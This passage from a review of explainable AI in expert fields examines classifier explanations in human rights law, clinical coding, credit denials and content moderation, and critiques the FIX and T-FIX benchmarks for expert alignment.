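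The students' results also suggest that Expert B's sufficiency criterion is strict. If law students can't predict the outcome from the complete facts, a few passages from those facts are unlikely to prove a violation. But the strictness of this criterion doesn't explain why most of MaRC's rationales also failed the easier criterion of supporting a violation.

Finally, even when the classifier uses relevant facts and the extractor finds them, the rationale may present them in a form that is hard to understand. *Vassallo v. Hungary* concerned a father's attempt to have his children returned to Spain. MaRC's passages included the constitutional court's suspension of the return orders, which is relevant to a complaint about delay. They also included "ibiza alone . b . went to hungary", which is hard to understand without the surrounding sentences. Expert A's version made it clear that the father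 had returned home to Ibiza alone and that the mother had taken the children to Hungary.

These explanations predict different results, so experiments could tell them apart. The table shows the results to expect if only one of them were true.

| Experiment | Extractor misreports the classifier | Classifier uses irrelevant cues | Fragments lose their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extracted passages, then the same amount of other text | Similar effect on the score | Extracted passages matter more | Extracted passages matter more |
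| Change a legally decisive fact and leave the rest | Prediction changes | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
| Show lawyers the full sentences around the fragments | They still reject them | They still reject them | They accept them |

The removal test should replace text differently from how MaRC did when selecting its passages, or it will favour MaRC. An edit must change every mention of the decisive fact, because judgments repeat themselves. Showing full sentences gives lawyers more text, so they should also judge randomly chosen fragments expanded to full sentences. A further check would be to cut Expert A's passages into pieces as short as the extractor's. If Expert B then rejected them too, the fragments' form would be enough to explain a rejection.

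The *Malayevy* fragments show that form is part of the problem, because nobody could judge the legal merit of "agreement . 7 . on". But the other two explanations are still possible, because the full sentence might contain an important fact or only the date of a hearing.

### How far do lawyers agree with each other?

Comparing a classifier with one lawyer assumes that another lawyer would mark much the same facts. Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Dissonance to Insights* with a dataset called RAVE. Two specialists in human rights law, both of whom had worked or trained at the Court, read the facts of 40 cases. For each article an applicant relied on, they predicted the outcome and highlighted the relevant text, which produced 76 case-article pairs.

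The mean kappa for the highlighted words was only 0.24, with three pairs below zero and none above 0.56. One expert marked an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373, out of about 2,764 words in a case. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how much each expert chose to mark.

Xu and colleagues compared agreement across different kinds of pairs.

| Feature of the pair | Mean kappa with the feature | Mean kappa without it | p |
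|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation missing from the Court's database record | 0.086 | 0.278 | below 0.001 |
| Article 6 at issue | 0.150 | 0.260 | 0.020 |
| Judges divided on the outcome | 0.344 | 0.218 | 0.002 |
| Listed by the Court as a key case | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.856 |

The database often omits an applicant's subsidiary allegations. Xu and colleagues restored these by hand, so the experts knew which articles were at issue, but not which allegations were the main ones. Article 6 is similarly ambiguous because it contains many separate rights. An expert who thinks the complaint is about delay will mark different facts from one who thinks it is about access to a lawyer. More precise instructions might reduce both ambiguities and raise agreement among the experts.

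Agreement was also lower for cases with more paragraphs (correlation −0.27). The higher agreement where the judges had divided was unexpected. Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have become settled by the time of the annotation, but the cases were recent, dating from 2019 to 2022. Perhaps judges tend to divide when a case depends on one easily identified dispute. Xu and colleagues ran seven such tests on pairs that often came from the same case, so the result for Article 6 is less certain than the one for missing allegations.

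Their result for differing predictions is harder to interpret. They report that the experts agreed more about the relevant facts when their predictions differed (mean kappa 0.341) than when they matched (0.225). But they also say they coded this variable as 1 when the predictions were the same. If so, 0.341 belongs to the pairs with matching predictions, and the result is reversed.

The averages suggest that the description of the coding is wrong. An overall mean of about 0.24 implies that only about one pair in seven belongs to the group with 0.341. Under the stated coding, those would be the only pairs in which both specialists predicted the same outcome, far fewer than expected by chance. If the original interpretation is right, lawyers can mark the same facts and draw opposite conclusions from them. Even then, the evidence is weak (p = 0.038), and the higher-scoring group contains only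 about a dozen pairs.

Xu and colleagues also compared the experts' highlights with those of classifiers. They used integrated gradients to score the words and a threshold to turn the scores into highlights. The table gives averages for three BERT-based models.

| Classifier's input | Micro F1 | Kappa with expert 1 | Kappa with expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and list of alleged articles | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
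| Facts and text of the article | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Giving the classifier the text of the article improved its predictions but left its agreement with the experts almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models might be right for the wrong reasons. That is plausible, but integrated gradients may have missed what the classifier gained from the article, especially since a highlight of the facts can't show how the classifier related them to the law. The classifiers' kappa of about 0.1 should also be compared with the 0.24 between the two experts rather than with 1, which makes their shortfall smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

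### Explaining a decision by earlier cases

In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) argue that highlighting the facts can never be enough. Lawyers justify a decision by relating the facts to earlier decisions (precedents), and no accepted legal theory says how individual words affect an outcome. Valvoda and Cotterell therefore explain a prediction by finding the training cases that influenced it.

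One could measure a training case's influence by deleting it and retraining the classifier, but repeating this for more than 8,000 cases would take too long. Valvoda and Cotterell use an approximation called an influence function:

influence of z on z′ = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here z is the earlier case and z′ is the new one. The loss, ℓ, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct outcome, so a lower loss is better. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how fast the loss changes with each of the classifier's learned values. H is a matrix describing how steeply the loss on the whole training set rises when those values move away from their trained settings.

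Suppose a classifier has only one learned value, the gradients are −2 for the earlier case and −3 for the new one, and H is 10. The influence is −(−3 × 1/10 × −2) = −0.6. Giving the earlier case slightly more weight in training would lower the loss on the new case, so the earlier case helps the classifier reach the correct outcome. A positive result would mean that the earlier case hinders the classifier.

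To compare this with judges' reasoning, Valvoda and Cotterell extracted citations from the judgments. They call a cited case "applied" if it had the same outcome as the new case and "distinguished" if it had a different one, since the judge then usually has to explain why the new case differs. They also used a much broader category, "claimed" precedent, which covers earlier cases about the same articles whether or not the judge cited them. The table gives rank correlations between the influence scores and each kind of precedent, for the classifier that matched best.

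| Kind of precedent | Claimed | Cited by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Applied, violation found | 0.180 | 0.013 |
| Applied, no violation found | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Distinguished, violation found | −0.026 | −0.003 |
| Distinguished, no violation found | −0.023 | −0.002 |

Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that the models use precedent differently from human judges. The highest correlation, 0.180, came from cases that merely involved the same articles and had the same outcome. For cases that judges cited, no correlation exceeded 0.013.

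However, the correlations for cited cases are low partly because citations are rare. Of about 7.6 million pairs of a training case and a test case, only 2,012 involve a cited, applied precedent in which the Court found a violation. Even a classifier that ranked all of these pairs above the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.03, and the observed 0.013 is nearly half of that. At 0.013, such a pair has a higher influence score than a randomly chosen other pair about 73% of the time, compared with about 69% for claimed precedent. Cited cases therefore influence the classifier more than the raw correlation suggests, but this could be mostly because they have the same outcome as the new case.

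The negative correlations for distinguished precedent fit this explanation. A judge may discuss an earlier case at length because it had the opposite outcome, whereas a classifier learns mainly that similar facts should receive the same label. A second kind of classifier, which separates "no violation" from "not claimed", had small positive correlations with distinguished claimed precedent. However, its overall correlation with precedent was lower (0.085 against 0.157), and its F1 was slightly higher (0.68 against 0.67).

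Like Prasad and colleagues' attributions, the influence scores explain the correct outcome rather than the one the classifier chose, so a lawyer can't use them to find which cases led to an error. Even with an accurate list of those cases, the lawyer would still have to work out which facts they share with the new one and why those facts matter under the article.

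## What must an explanation contain to meet a field's standards?

A list of influential words or earlier cases leaves the reader to work out why they support the decision. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided practical arguments into parts, which helps identify what such a list omits. The table applies his scheme to his own example, about a man called Harry, and to a diagnosis code in a patient's record.

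| Part | Toulmin's example | Diagnosis code |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The patient has diabetic kidney disease |
| Evidence | Harry was born in Bermuda | The doctor wrote "type 2 diabetes" and "chronic kidney disease" |
| Rule linking the evidence to the claim | People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects | Coders treat these two conditions as related |
| Backing for the rule | British nationality law | The official coding guidelines |
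| Qualification | "Presumably" | The link is a presumption |
| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were foreigners | Unless the doctor wrote that the conditions are unrelated |

A highlight supplies only the evidence. The two phrases in the patient's record may be pages apart, and the rule that connects them is in the coding guidelines, not in the record. An attribution could give a negative number to a doctor's remark that the conditions are unrelated, but the number wouldn't show that the remark stops the rule from applying rather than just counting against the code.

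Fields differ in which of these parts they require, and in whether the argument has to describe how someone actually reached the decision.

### Evidence for a diagnosis code

US hospitals and doctors report diagnoses using the roughly 69,000 codes in ICD-10-CM. Professional coders read each patient's record and choose the codes, often with software that suggests codes and shows the supporting text. US law requires coders to follow the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting*, published by two federal agencies, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). The current edition (CMS and NCHS, 2026) took effect on 1 October 2026.

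Under these rules, the evidence for a code is a doctor's or other provider's statement that the patient has the condition, not the clinical findings behind it. An explanation that highlights a cough, a fever and a shadow on an X-ray might persuade a doctor that the patient has pneumonia, but it wouldn't support the code if no provider had diagnosed pneumonia.

The author of a note, the setting and the wording also matter:

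| Text in the record | What the coder may do |
|---|---|
| "BMI 38", written by a dietitian | Code the body mass index, but only if the provider has diagnosed a related condition such as obesity |
| "Probable pneumonia", from an outpatient visit | Code the symptoms, not pneumonia |
| "Pneumonia", with no type given | Use the code for unspecified pneumonia |
| Two notes that contradict each other | Ask the provider |

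A highlight of the word "pneumonia" would look the same in the second and third rows, although the word supports the code only in the third. Hospitals code uncertain diagnoses differently for inpatients, so an explanation also has to identify the setting.

Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, had professional coders mark the evidence for each code in 302 intensive care patients' records. The average passage was only about two tokens long, so a short highlight, which was often useless to the human rights lawyers, can be enough here if it names a condition. In a sample of 50 passages, the researchers' best model matched 30 of the 33 single-token passages exactly but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. For example, it highlighted "peptic" where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease". Coders made similar mistakes, such as marking "effusions" instead of "bilateral pleural effusions".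 The annotation software also couldn't join two separate passages into one piece of evidence, which the diabetes example needs.

Coders normally stop looking once they have enough evidence for a code. One team in the study worked this way and marked about 1.2 passages per code. Another team, which specialised in billing for doctors' services, had instructions to mark all the evidence in 52 of the records and marked about 3.4 passages per code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) also finds roughly three times as much evidence when coders are told to be complete. The teams followed different coding rules, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

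On three trial records, agreement between two coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 for the first team and 0.24 for the second. Some of this disagreement was harmless, because the coders had marked the same evidence in different places or disagreed about optional codes. After the coders reviewed each other's work and a supervisor resolved the remaining disagreements, alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. *Code Like Humans* (2025) cites these higher values as a strength of the dataset. They show that coders can agree on an answer after review, but not that a coder working alone would reach it.

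More than 37% of the records also lacked notes on operations, so the coders couldn't confirm some of the procedures the hospital had originally coded. Software that reports only "no supporting text found" would give the same message whether the document was missing or the operation never happened.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Under Regulation B, a US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that scored the age of the applicant's car has to say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Giving more than four reasons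 is unlikely to help the applicant.

The standard for credit notices is almost the reverse of the one in clinical coding, where a code is correct if the record supports it, however the coder or the software found it. A credit notice must report the reasons the lender relied on, not others that would have justified the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues connect this requirement with the law's purposes. Lawmakers wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their reasons, which doesn't work if a lender can substitute a harmless reason for the real one. They also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to notice errors in their records. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew circulars that had applied the requirement explicitly to complex algorithms, but the requirement is still in force.

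The reason must also be specific. A lender may not say only that the applicant failed its internal standards or its scoring system, according to the regulation's text as quoted in *reg b adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum. Under an appendix reproduced by CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". Attribution methods that group related fields can fail this requirement. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group of credit card fields doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the available credit.

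Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure, proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, for choosing which reasons to list in a notice of credit denial. The procedure groups related data fields, such as the length of a credit history, into factors. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors, and the notice names those with the largest shares. The data are tabular, so the case doesn't show how well the procedure would work on text.

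The choice of reference applicant can change the main reason. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.1 for each missing year of credit history and by 0.3 for each extra 10 percentage points of available credit in use. An applicant has 3 years of history and uses 60% of the available credit.

| Reference applicant | Share for short history | Share for heavy credit use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved: 5 years, 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 | Heavy credit use |
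| Strong: 15 years, 30% | 1.2 | 0.9 | Short history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender did not approve the application. One of the CFPB's example methods also uses applicants at or just above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows this choice, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

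Joint effects are harder to handle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short history and heavy credit use together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

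A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the last column fails in the opposite case, where either of two problems alone brings the full penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing. The regulation doesn't specify how to divide joint effects. A notice with four reasons would avoid the problem here, but an application may have many more factors.

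### Decisions under a written policy

A platform that removes a post usually cites one of its published rules. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act generally requires the platform to tell the user which facts it relied on, which of its terms the post broke and why, and whether it used automated means. The user therefore needs both a justification under the policy and some information about how the platform decided.

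Suppose a policy bans slurs but lets people quote one to condemn it. A classifier may highlight the same slur in an attack and in a victim's complaint about the attack. To justify removing a post, the explanation has to include both the ban and the reason the exception doesn't apply.

A post may also break several rules. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied this problem in computer access rules and US benefit rules, but the same logic applies to content moderation. In one case, a family applies for public housing with assets above the limit and a suitable home of its own, either of which is enough to bar it. A language model explained the refusal by the assets alone. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be refused because of the home.

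Arunkumar V calls an explanation "recourse-valid" if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person asked for. Such an explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every independent ground for refusal. In six of the seven sets of rules, at least 95% of the refusals with several grounds had no single correct reason that was enough. Every possible combination of facts counts equally in that figure, so it is not the rate among real applicants.

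He then tested explanations written by 20 language models. When a refusal had several grounds, whether an explanation cited a true reason predicted no better than chance whether acting on it could work. The five strongest commercial models wrote recourse-valid explanations for 92% to 99% of these refusals, but most of the reasoning models fell below 80% when there were four or more grounds. Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because an explanation only has to cite the right facts, not say how to change them.

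### A list of contents

The following list, which no law or study sets out, combines Toulmin's scheme, the rules of the three settings, and the evidence about annotators and lawyers in the preceding sections.

| Content | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Evidence in the units the field uses | "Peptic" names no disease, and fragments of a court case lose the order of events |
| The criterion applied | A user can't tell which rule a post broke |
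| The link between the evidence and the criterion | A reader can't see why two separate diagnoses support one code |
| Contrary evidence and exceptions | A quoted slur looks like an attack |
| Missing information | A missing document looks like an event that never happened |
| The range of competent opinion | A disputed label looks settled |
| What the explanation claims about the model, and how developers tested it | A justification looks like a report of the computation |

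The first six items correspond roughly to Toulmin's parts. The last has no counterpart because his scheme covers whether an argument supports its conclusion, not how anyone reached it.

One objection is that nobody will read an explanation this long. The credit rules partly support this objection, since they require neither a link nor contrary evidence, and they discourage long lists of reasons. A lender or platform could send a short notice and keep the full explanation for appeals and audits. However, shortening an explanation shouldn't change what it claims about the model, and a short notice about a policy decision should still cover every independent ground.

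The range of opinion has the weakest support in the fields' own rules. Clinical coders must ask the provider about a conflict rather than report both sides, and credit notices have no place for a second opinion. It belongs on the list because specialists disagree. In Xu and colleagues' study, for example, the two human rights lawyers disagreed about which facts mattered. But an explanation should describe a range only if someone has measured it, because a stock phrase such as "some experts may disagree" would be true of almost any case.

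Claims about the model need particular care when a language model writes the explanation. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to explain a credit denial, again from tabular data. The paper rates the letter "fully faithful" because its values, signs and ranking match the SHAP results. This match shows that the letter reports the SHAP results correctly, but not that SHAP explains the decision correctly. The letter also states that longer loans significantly increase the perceived risk of default, but one applicant's SHAP values can't establish such a general claim.

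### One eviction, three explanations

In an invented case, Ms K. and her two children have lived with her mother, a council tenant, for eleven years. When her mother dies, the city asks a court to evict the family. The court orders the eviction because Ms K. is not a tenant, and refuses to consider her circumstances. The city has other families waiting for housing and has offered her a hostel room. Given these facts, a classifier assigns a probability of 0.81 to "violation of Article 8".

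A heat map might show "children" +0.31, "evict" +0.22, "hostel" +0.09, "refuses" +0.04 and "tenant" −0.12. If the method is accurate, a developer can tell from these scores that the mention of children matters most to the classifier, but the scores don't explain to a lawyer why the presence of children should decide the case.

A selected rationale might be the phrases "evict the family" and "two children". These are easier to read, but they don't describe a violation, because states may lawfully evict families with children.

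A domain-aligned explanation would look more like this:

| Content | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Evidence | A court ordered the eviction and refused to consider the family's circumstances. |
| Criterion | A state may interfere with someone's home only if this is lawful and necessary in a democratic society. A person at risk of losing a home should be able to have a tribunal decide whether the loss is proportionate (*McCann v. the United Kingdom*, 2008). |
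| Link | The court asked only whether Ms K. was a tenant, so it never weighed the loss of her home against the city's reasons. |
| Contrary evidence | Other families needed the flat, and the city offered a hostel room. These facts may make the eviction proportionate, but they don't show that a tribunal considered the question. |
| Missing information | The facts don't say whether Ms K. could have taken the question to another court. |
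| Range of opinion | Two of three lawyers who read the facts would find a violation. The third would first want the missing information. |
| Claim about the model | The classifier was not designed to apply this criterion. Deleting the court's refusal lowers the probability to 0.77, about the same as deleting random text of equal length. Deleting the children lowers it to 0.52. Changing "refuses to consider" to "considers in detail" leaves it at 0.80. |

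The first six rows might satisfy a lawyer. The tests in the last row show that the classifier responds mainly to the children and hardly at all to the fact the legal argument depends on. Without that row, this would be the most misleading of the three explanations, because it would attribute legal reasoning to the classifier that it didn't perform.

### A justification or a report?

If a model never used a rule, an explanation that cites the rule justifies the label but doesn't report how the model produced it. Leaving the rule out makes the explanation more faithful, but then it no longer meets the field's standard.

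Judges' written reasons may not be what moved them either, but those reasons have consequences that a classifier's explanation lacks. A higher court can overturn the decision if the reasons are bad, and people can expect the judge to apply the same rule in the next case. A classifier that responds to mentions of children will keep doing so whatever rule its explanations cite. Someone who reads the explanation of Ms K.'s case and concludes that the classifier checks for a tribunal's decision will make wrong predictions about other eviction cases.

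The simplest remedy is to label the text as a justification and report the results of tests on the model separately. This is enough for clinical coding, where a coder can check the cited passage against the record and the guidelines. It works less well when readers can't check the argument. A language model can often write a respectable argument for a wrong classification, so it should also have to write the best case for the opposite one. Labeling the text this way doesn't help with credit notices, because the law requires the actual reasons for the decision.

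Another remedy is to change the model so that it applies the criteria. In Ms K.'s case, one part of the system could answer separate questions, such as whether the eviction was lawful and whether a tribunal considered if it was proportionate. A simple program would then derive the label from the answers. The explanation "No tribunal considered whether the eviction was proportionate" would accurately describe that last step. Where a policy consists entirely of exact rules, as with public housing eligibility, a program can calculate every ground for refusal. Arunkumar V argues that explanations of such decisions should come from the decision rules.

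For text, the same problem can then arise in the separate answers. The model might answer "no tribunal" because the facts mention children. Developers can test this by changing "refuses to consider" to "considers in detail" and checking that the answer changes. They also need experts to label each condition, because if they train the system only on final outcomes, the answers may become an arbitrary code for the outcome, as the words "a" and "that" did in the select-then-predict example. Even if each answer is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, a case that depends on three answers will have all three right only 73% of the time. And a standard such as "necessary in a democratic society" may involve weighing considerations that don't divide neatly into yes-or-no questions.

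The third remedy is to decline to explain. This is better than inventing a reason, but if the decision stands, the applicant or user is left with a refusal and no stated reason to contest. Declining to explain should therefore usually mean passing the case to a person who makes the decision and gives their own reasons. US credit rules already work this way. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses the loan, the notice must cite what the employee reviewed. Passing the case to a person only helps if that person reviews it, rather than approving every output and signing a prepared justification.

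A clinical coder can use a labelled justification because the coder can check the code against the patient's record. A lender needs either a model whose actual reasons it can state or a person to make the decision. A platform that claims to enforce a written policy has to show that its classifier applies the policy's conditions. If edits like the one in Ms K.'s case show that it doesn't, the platform should use the classifier only to choose which posts a moderator reads.

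## Can alignment with expert reasoning be measured?

A lawyer or doctor can check an explanation against their field's criteria, but paying one to read thousands of explanations every time a developer changes a model would be far too expensive. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have tried to avoid this expense by collecting the experts' criteria once and having a program do the checking. They started with explanations made of groups of words or pixels and later extended the approach to explanations written in sentences. Both versions produce a score for how well an explanation aligns with the experts' criteria.

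### Scoring groups of words

Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, start from the observation that experts don't reason about single words or pixels. A surgeon looks for organs, and a psychologist who studies politeness looks for apologies, thanks and softened requests. FIX therefore scores groups of input features, which in a text are sets of words. A function called ExpertAlign gives each group a value from 0 to 1, and the score for the text is

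FIXScore = (1/d) Σᵢ [average ExpertAlign of the groups that contain word i]

where d is the number of words, and a word that belongs to no group counts as 0. Suppose that a method finds three groups in "Sorry, could you check it?", with these invented values:

| Word | Groups that contain it | Word's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sorry | {Sorry}: 1.0 | 1.0 |
| could | {could, you}: 0.8 | 0.8 |
| you | {could, you}: 0.8; {you, check}: 0.2 | 0.5 |
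| check | {you, check}: 0.2 | 0.2 |
| it | none | 0 |

The average is 0.5. A method can't raise a perfect score by repeating a group, but it can improve its score by finding good groups for words it has not yet covered.

Where experts have marked the right groups, ExpertAlign measures how much a given group overlaps with the closest of them. Otherwise, it uses a formula based on the experts' advice. For politeness, Jin and colleagues took lists of words that express gratitude, apology and so on, and averaged the embeddings in each list. A group's value is the average similarity between its words and the list that best matches the group.

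On this measure, single words scored 0.685, phrases 0.635 and whole sentences 0.611. Jin and colleagues conclude that single words are the most expert-aligned features for politeness. But splitting a phrase or sentence into words can never lower the score, because words in a group must share one list, while each word on its own can match the list that suits it best. Random groups of words scored 0.648, higher than real phrases. The result therefore shows little about which units a psychologist would find meaningful.

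### From groups of words to claims

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to written explanations and identifies three obstacles. An explanation can repeat the same evidence in different words and be credited each time. It can also mention things that are not in the input. Finally, some evidence counts only in combination. For example, one checklist for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, requires at least two abnormal signs, so a fever alone doesn't meet it.

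T-FIX has four stages, and a language model acts as the judge in the first three:

1. Split the explanation into claims that each state one fact, and merge restatements.
2. Drop any claim that the input doesn't support or that doesn't help to explain the label.
3. For each expert criterion, collect the related claims and judge whether together they match it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0).
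4. Give each claim the highest score of any group it belongs to, and average over all the claims.

In symbols, with K[i] for the criteria whose groups contain claim i:

score of claim i = max of ExpertAlign(k) over the criteria k in K[i], or 0 if K[i] is empty

T-FIXscore = (1/n) Σᵢ score of claim i

The number n includes the claims dropped in stage 2, which count as 0. About 77% of claims pass that stage on average, so the dropped claims alone keep the overall average below about 0.77.

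Havaldar and colleagues use a claim's highest score against any one criterion, because a sound claim may also be loosely related to other criteria. A fast heart rate might score 1 on one sepsis criterion and 0.5 on another, and averaging would reduce its score to 0.75. They prove that taking the maximum is the only rule that meets four conditions. But those conditions already require that weaker matches have no effect on the claim's score, so the proof adds little to the argument.

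Suppose a model rates the message "Sorry to bother you again. Could you check this by Friday?" as somewhat polite, and the judge extracts five claims from the model's explanation. The scores below are invented.

| Claim | Criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The writer apologises | Apologies | 1 |
| "Could you" softens the request | Indirect requests | 1 |
| The deadline adds some pressure | Urgency | 0.5 |
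| The message has two sentences | None | 0 |
| The writer and reader are friends | Dropped, because the text doesn't say so | 0 |

The average is 0.5. If the explanation had contained only the first two claims, it would have scored 1.0. Some of that gain is deserved, since the last two claims are irrelevant and invented. But the shorter explanation also omits the deadline, which is the main reason the message is only somewhat polite. The score measures the share of stated claims an expert would accept, and does not reward complete reasoning. An explanation that includes contrary evidence may even score lower, because stage 2 keeps only claims that help explain the label.

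### Six models on seven tasks

Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models, accessed in January 2026, on 100 examples from each of seven tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Only two of the tasks, politeness and emotion, involve classifying prose. The table gives the highest and lowest average for each task, across all the models and four styles of prompt.

| Task | Input | Lowest | Highest |
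|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the universe | Maps of matter | 0.626 | 0.907 |
| Type of astronomical object | Brightness over time | 0.537 | 0.891 |
| Politeness | Wikipedia editors' messages | 0.641 | 0.898 |
| Emotion | Reddit comments | 0.655 | 0.916 |
| Safe areas in gallbladder surgery | Camera image | 0.506 | 0.772 |
| Cardiac arrest | Heart trace and patient's background | 0.221 | 0.675 |
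| Sepsis | Health record over time | 0.300 | 0.562 |

The paper's text gives scores of 0.22 to 0.68 for medicine, but its results for gallbladder surgery go up to 0.772. Sepsis was the hardest task for most of the models. The score does not distinguish between explanations that cite things missing from the record and those that cite real findings doctors consider unimportant, because both count as 0.

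The plain prompt asked for a label and three to five sentences of explanation. The other three asked the model to reason step by step, question itself, or break the task into smaller questions. None of these three reliably helped. On the two prose tasks, self-questioning and smaller questions lowered the score for every model. Both prompts told the model to describe its questions and answers in the explanation, and such sentences probably match no criterion, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the reasoning got worse.

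Explanations could score high even when the label was wrong. On emotion, Claude Opus 4.5 with the plain prompt chose the annotators' label for only 30% of the comments, yet its explanations averaged 0.916. Even if every explanation of a correct label scored 1, the explanations of wrong labels must have averaged at least 0.88. Some of these labels may be defensible, since there are 28 to choose from and several are close in meaning. But the criteria also make high scores easy to reach, because they describe kinds of evidence, such as a pleasant tone or an exclamation mark, that can fit several labels. An explanation can cite a pleasant tone in support of joy, admiration or relief.

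Correlations between expert alignment and accuracy were mostly insignificant. Havaldar and colleagues call the two "orthogonal", which is too strong because their tests could easily have missed weak relationships. By their own calculation, 100 examples give an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but only a 52% chance for 0.2 and 17% for 0.1.

They also found that explanations used a wider spread of criteria in the tasks with higher scores, and suggested that good explanations may need this breadth. The length of the criteria lists might explain the pattern just as well, because a longer list allows a wider spread and gives each claim more chances to match a criterion. Politeness has 19 criteria and emotion has 18, but gallbladder surgery has only nine. Length can't be the whole explanation, however, because the maps of matter have only six criteria and high scores.

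### How far to trust the criteria and the judge

Experts helped revise the judge's instructions, and their feedback led to the grouping stage and the three-point scale. However, a language model, OpenAI's o3, searched the literature and drafted the criteria for each task. Ten experts then removed, added and revised items, leaving about 90% of the proposed criteria unchanged. The drafts may have been good, or the experts may have accepted them too readily. People find it easier to spot an error in a list than to notice what it lacks, so the experts may have missed omissions. *RubricBench* (2026) suggests that language models can omit criteria, since the best method it tested recovered only 53.8% of those written by people. That test concerned criteria for individual requests, which may be harder to guess than general principles. Having a second group of experts write lists without seeing the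 drafts would show how much the drafts influenced the first group.

Some of the criteria are also loose. Under one politeness criterion, addressing the reader as "you" may show engagement or sound accusing, depending on the context, so a model can cite "you" to support either label and still match the criterion. For cardiac arrest, the specialists found a definition that treated 30 as an "advanced age".

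To check the judge, Havaldar and colleagues annotated 35 explanations, five per task, with two annotators for each.

| Stage | Items checked | Accuracy | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 35 | 0.943 | 0.717 |
| Filtering and grouping | 295 | 0.871 | 0.402 |
| Scoring against criteria | 211 | 0.923 | 0.405 |

The accuracy figures count a borderline output as half right. The annotators, all doctoral students in machine learning, co-wrote the paper and were trained by the experts. They reviewed the judge's output instead of scoring the claims independently, and seeing an answer first makes it easier to agree with. Even with the same training, annotators often disagreed about which outputs were wrong, with kappas of about 0.40.

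The experts also reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task and largely agreed with the judge, though Havaldar and colleagues give no figure for this agreement. The psychologists found that the judge recognised "thank you" and "please" reliably but scored phrases such as "could you" and "I think" too highly, since these are not always polite. In the example about Friday's deadline, the psychologists might therefore give the second claim only 0.5. The judge also did poorly with irony and mixed feelings, where an explanation of an emotion label would be most useful.

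Changing the judge can change the ranking. In a check with three judges on three tasks, Qwen2.5-VL ranked GPT-5.2's explanations of the surgical images first, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ranked them second and GPT-5-mini ranked them last. Havaldar and colleagues describe the rankings as largely consistent, which is true of the maps of matter, where all three judges put the two Claude models at the bottom. On emotion, GPT-5-mini gave every model a higher score than either of the other judges did, so a score of 0.9 can't be interpreted without knowing which judge gave it. GPT-5-mini also graded its own explanations, but it didn't consistently favour them, and on emotion it ranked them last.

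Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that more experts and a larger annotation study would have been better. They reply that anyone worried about the judge can replace it. Their own experts reached consensus on the criteria, but a user who disagrees can substitute another list and recalculate the scores. This is a good answer for someone who knows whose standard to apply, but it doesn't help someone choose a list for comparing models in a contested field. The fairest course there would be to publish a score for each side's list.

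Swapping also makes it possible to leave out the experts. Under the instructions for adding a new field, users generate criteria with a language model, and expert review is optional. Without that review, one language model would be grading another against a list written by a third, which would not be evidence of alignment with experts. In human rights law, as described earlier, language models agreed with each other far more than with a lawyer.

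### A high score is not evidence of faithfulness

The T-FIX formula uses the explanation, the input, the label and the criteria. The procedure never changes the input and reruns the classifier. In Stage 2, a judge assesses whether a claim helps explain why the model predicted the label, but the judge can't see inside the model, so it can only decide whether the claim would be a sensible reason.

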